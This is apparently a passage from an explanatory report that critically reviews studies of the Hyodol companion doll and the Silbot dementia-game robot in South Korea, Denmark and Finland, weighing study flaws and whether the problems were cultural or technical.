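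The groups differed more in family contact and depression. Of the 24 people who kept the doll, 13 were in touch with their children only once every six months or less, while all 11 who returned it had contact at least every three months. Nine of those who kept it had been diagnosed with depression, compared with none of those who returned it. All 11 who returned it were women, while a third of those who kept it were men. Lee and colleagues compared the groups on 17 characteristics, so one such difference could well be due to chance, but the link with family contact makes sense for a doll that plays a grandchild.

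Lee and colleagues write that people who kept the doll spent more time alone than those who returned it, but their own table shows the opposite, with 13.2 hours a day alone for those who kept it and 18.9 for those who returned it. The table is probably right, since 10 of the 11 who returned the doll lived alone, compared with 15 of the 24 who kept it. A sudden voice may be more alarming in an empty home than in one where people talk. One couple who kept the doll took it to the park in the husband's backpack, sat it between them on a bench and chatted. The wife said they argued less.

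Lee and colleagues note that most South Koreans of the same age kept the doll when given one for free. But older people in South Korea may keep a doll to avoid disappointing the caregiver who brought it, whereas the researchers explicitly asked the immigrants whether they wanted to keep theirs. The American figure may therefore be a better guide than the Korean one to how many people want a Hyodol.

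The effect on health is unclear because the study had no control group. Scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell by 4.4 points among people who kept the doll and 1.4 among those who returned it, a difference that chance could explain. Those who kept it included all the people with diagnosed depression, so they probably had more room to improve. The researchers also report that participants took their medicine more reliably. But the researchers say higher scores on their scale mean worse habits, and the scores went up, so either the description or the conclusion is wrong.

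Sharing a language and culture with the doll was therefore not enough to make people want it, though it may have been necessary. Many participants had few chances to speak Korean, and those who liked the doll enjoyed its songs and endearments in their own language. No participant had an English-speaking doll for comparison, so it is unclear how much the language mattered.

### Hyodol among disabled people and middle-aged men

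*Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* reports a later pilot that Lee led in South Korea. All the participants were Korean, but most were not the doll's intended users. From April to December 2024, four older adults, four middle-aged men living alone and four people with severe disabilities lived with a Hyodol that used ChatGPT-3.5 to hold conversations. All but one of the 12 lived alone. The table combines the team's figures for each group.

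| | Older adults | Middle-aged men | People with disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 72 to 91 | 57 to 63 | 54 to 69 |
| Exchanges with the doll | 3,533 | 8,378 | 1,492 |
| Exchanges per person per day | 3.5 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| Share expressing emotion | 29.0% | 26.1% | 17.2% |
| Share about social life and activities | 8.1% | 8.0% | 15.4% |
| How they treated the doll | family member | friend or colleague | understanding companion |

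Only the older adults generally treated the doll as a grandchild, the role its designer had written for it. They told it they loved it and asked whether it had eaten. The men treated it as an equal, asking its opinion, suggesting they smoke together and asking it to find them a girlfriend. Three of the four men had never married, so a grandchild had no obvious place in their lives. People in the third group suggested praying with the doll or going to the hairdresser together.

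The groups' behaviour also changed in similar ways over the eight months. In the first two months, people mostly gave the doll short commands, such as to sing. Later they greeted it, confided in it and asked how it was feeling. A user who did not want a grandchild could apparently ignore that part of the design and still talk to the doll for months. This was probably easier with a doll that used a language model, and could answer a remark about cigarettes, than with the scripted doll, which would have kept asking for a hug.

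Talking to the doll a lot did not make the men less lonely. Loneliness scores improved modestly for some participants in the other two groups, but stayed the same or rose for several of the men who talked to it most. The research team suggests that closeness to a robot may make some people more aware of what they lack. The men could also have talked more because they were becoming lonelier. They complained to the doll about technical faults, were gloomy about politics and spoke harshly about themselves. A doll could do little about most of the causes, such as money, status or family conflict. Loneliness was first measured in spring and last in December, but the change of season should have affected all three groups.

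On average, the men used the doll far more than the people it was designed for did, so a mismatch between its grandchild role and the men's lives is a weak explanation for their loneliness. But the men's average depends heavily on one 57-year-old, who accounted for 4,943 exchanges, more than a third of the total for all 12 participants. The other three men averaged 4.6 a day.

The disabled participants' low use could be due to their health or to the technology. Two had disabilities caused by brain lesions, and one, a man of 54, had only 74 exchanges in eight months. The researchers interpret repeated questions such as "Did you hear me?" as a wish for acknowledgement. But speech recognition software often makes errors when a brain injury has affected the user's speech, so these users may have been checking whether the doll had understood them. Error rates for the speech recognition would help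 to settle this, but the study does not report them.

The pilot also can't show how many men or disabled people would reject Hyodol, because the researchers chose participants who already used it regularly. The criterion was an average of at least one exchange a day, although two of the 12 fell short of that over the whole study. Comparisons between groups are unreliable too. The older women averaged 1,476 exchanges and the older men 291, but each average comes from only two people.

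### A Korean class where the instructor talked over the robot

The Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) developed Silbot to teach English in primary schools, with a teacher controlling it from another room. Before it left South Korea, its engineers reprogrammed it to lead games meant to prevent or slow dementia. The version that went to Europe was egg-shaped, with a cartoon-like face and two flippers, and was about 105 cm tall and 30 kg. It moved around a chequered floor, explained the rules and encouraged players while they answered on tablets. In one game, players had to memorise the robot's route and then walk it themselves.

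Jeon (2018), in *Talking Over the Robot*, describes dementia-prevention classes with Silbot at a regional health centre in South Korea. Jeon found that the classes relied heavily on the instructors, who used their tone of voice, movements and teaching tricks to make up for the robot's limited functions and social awkwardness, and sometimes spoke over it. Jeon calls this a "strained collaboration" and links the strain to uncertainty about whether Silbot was a teacher or a piece of teaching equipment. The robot could be useful or get in the way, depending on what the instructor needed and how the class reacted.

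In this class, the instructor had to help a Korean robot that spoke Korean to Korean pupils, so the robot's need for help cannot be put down to its being foreign. The finding comes from observing classes at one centre, but it is a baseline for judging the problems that European staff later had with the same robot.

### What Aarhus rewrote and Helsinki rejected

Aarhus, in Denmark, and Helsinki, in Finland, tested Silbot between autumn 2011 and early 2012. Much of what is known about the tests comes from *Studying robots outside the lab* (Blond 2019), which combines project documents and interviews from 2015 to 2017 with observation of later classes in Aarhus. The interviewees were recalling events from several years earlier, but an instructor's journal and the project reports provide some evidence from the time.

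In Aarhus, only 8 of the 16 promised games worked at first. Bright sunlight interfered with the robot's sensors, and more than once the robot drove off its floor into a wall or furniture. A later model also drove off its floor during Blond's fieldwork and hit the table in front of him. Tablets froze or ran out of battery during games.

The translators had put Silbot's lines into Danish word for word, and the robot turned out to be rude. It scolded people who were slow, played loud boos after wrong answers and, according to Blond and Schiølin's *Lost in Translation?*, even suggested that players who failed were drunk. Its pronunciation was poor, so a question about whether players were enjoying themselves (*morer*) sounded like one about whether they were murdering (*morder*). Older people were startled at first, then laughed and excused the robot as not knowing any better.

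The Danish instructors did much the same work as their Korean counterparts. They repeated the robot's words, explained the games on a blackboard and let people finish a puzzle after time ran out. When Silbot told a class to hurry up, one instructor joked that the robot might be tired of playing the same games. The first instructor told new colleagues that Silbot was not pedagogical at all, so the instructors had to be.

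The city bought three of the robots and asked the developers for changes. It shortened the 90-minute sessions, had the harshest phrases removed and asked for more time in the games. The robot's stories and songs now included tales of Viking kings, rune stones and popular Danish ballads. Staff wrote a manual describing each game, its purpose and how to teach it. In 2012, the developers supplied a new model, Silbot-3, built partly to Danish requirements. It was taller and lighter, with jointed arms in place of flippers and a woman's face on a small screen.

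Helsinki ended its collaboration after the test. The project team judged the robots unreliable, unnecessary and too expensive, and found that they could not replace an instructor or make the instructor's work easier. Staff also could not make small adjustments. Some older Finns found the robot's exaggerated facial expressions childish, whereas the Korean developers considered clear expressions important for trust.

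### Which of Silbot's problems were cultural

Blond argues in *Travelling Robots and Their Cultural Baggage* that Silbot, the imported robot, brought unfamiliar ideas about care, health and human nature. The Danish project team also concluded that Silbot needed more adjustment to Danish culture. The songs and stories did need adjusting, because unfamiliar material would make a memory exercise harder for reasons unrelated to memory. A local team can easily fix this by replacing a Korean tale with a Danish one.

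It is less clear whether the scolding was a cultural mismatch. The Danish team saw it as a poor fit with how people learn in Denmark, and expectations of teachers may well differ between Denmark and South Korea. But a word-for-word translation can make a mild remark sound harsh, and a robot first built for schoolchildren may have kept a classroom manner that would annoy older people anywhere. The same could be true of the expressive face that some Finns disliked. Jeon's account of Silbot's awkwardness in South Korea suggests that moving the robot abroad was not the only cause of its problems. It would be much easier to tell if researchers had recorded how Korean pupils reacted to the boos and the time limits.

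Most of the other problems were not cultural. Crashes, frozen tablets and missing games were technical faults. One game failed to register some of the Danes' movements because its designers had based it on the average height of Koreans, which is a physical mismatch. Training, a manual and patient instructors reduced several of these problems without adapting the robot to Danish culture.

The different decisions in Aarhus and Helsinki are also difficult to explain by culture. Denmark and Finland both have Nordic welfare systems, and neither shares South Korea's language or customs. The two cities differed in what they hoped for and how patient they were. The Finnish test was meant to find extra help for a growing care sector, according to Innoconnections' *robots join in on elderly care* (2011), and a robot that needed a full-time instructor did not provide it. Aarhus kept the instructor and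 built a class around the robot.

Because of that choice, Aarhus needed more than five years to make the robot's use routine, by Blond's estimate. An occupational therapist continued to teach the classes every week, with Silbot as her assistant. Blond's evidence covers how staff kept the classes going, so it cannot show whether they slowed anyone's dementia. The project manager said the system would always need people around it.

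Aarhus could rewrite the lessons, but it never gained full control of the robot. The developers had written the settings into the program code, with no simple screen for changing them, and insisted on making every adjustment themselves. The city bought the rights to the games and the robot, but it could not legally sell them, and no company agreed to do so. By the time of Blond's study, contact with the Korean developers had slowed, and staff were unsure whether they would still get full technical support.
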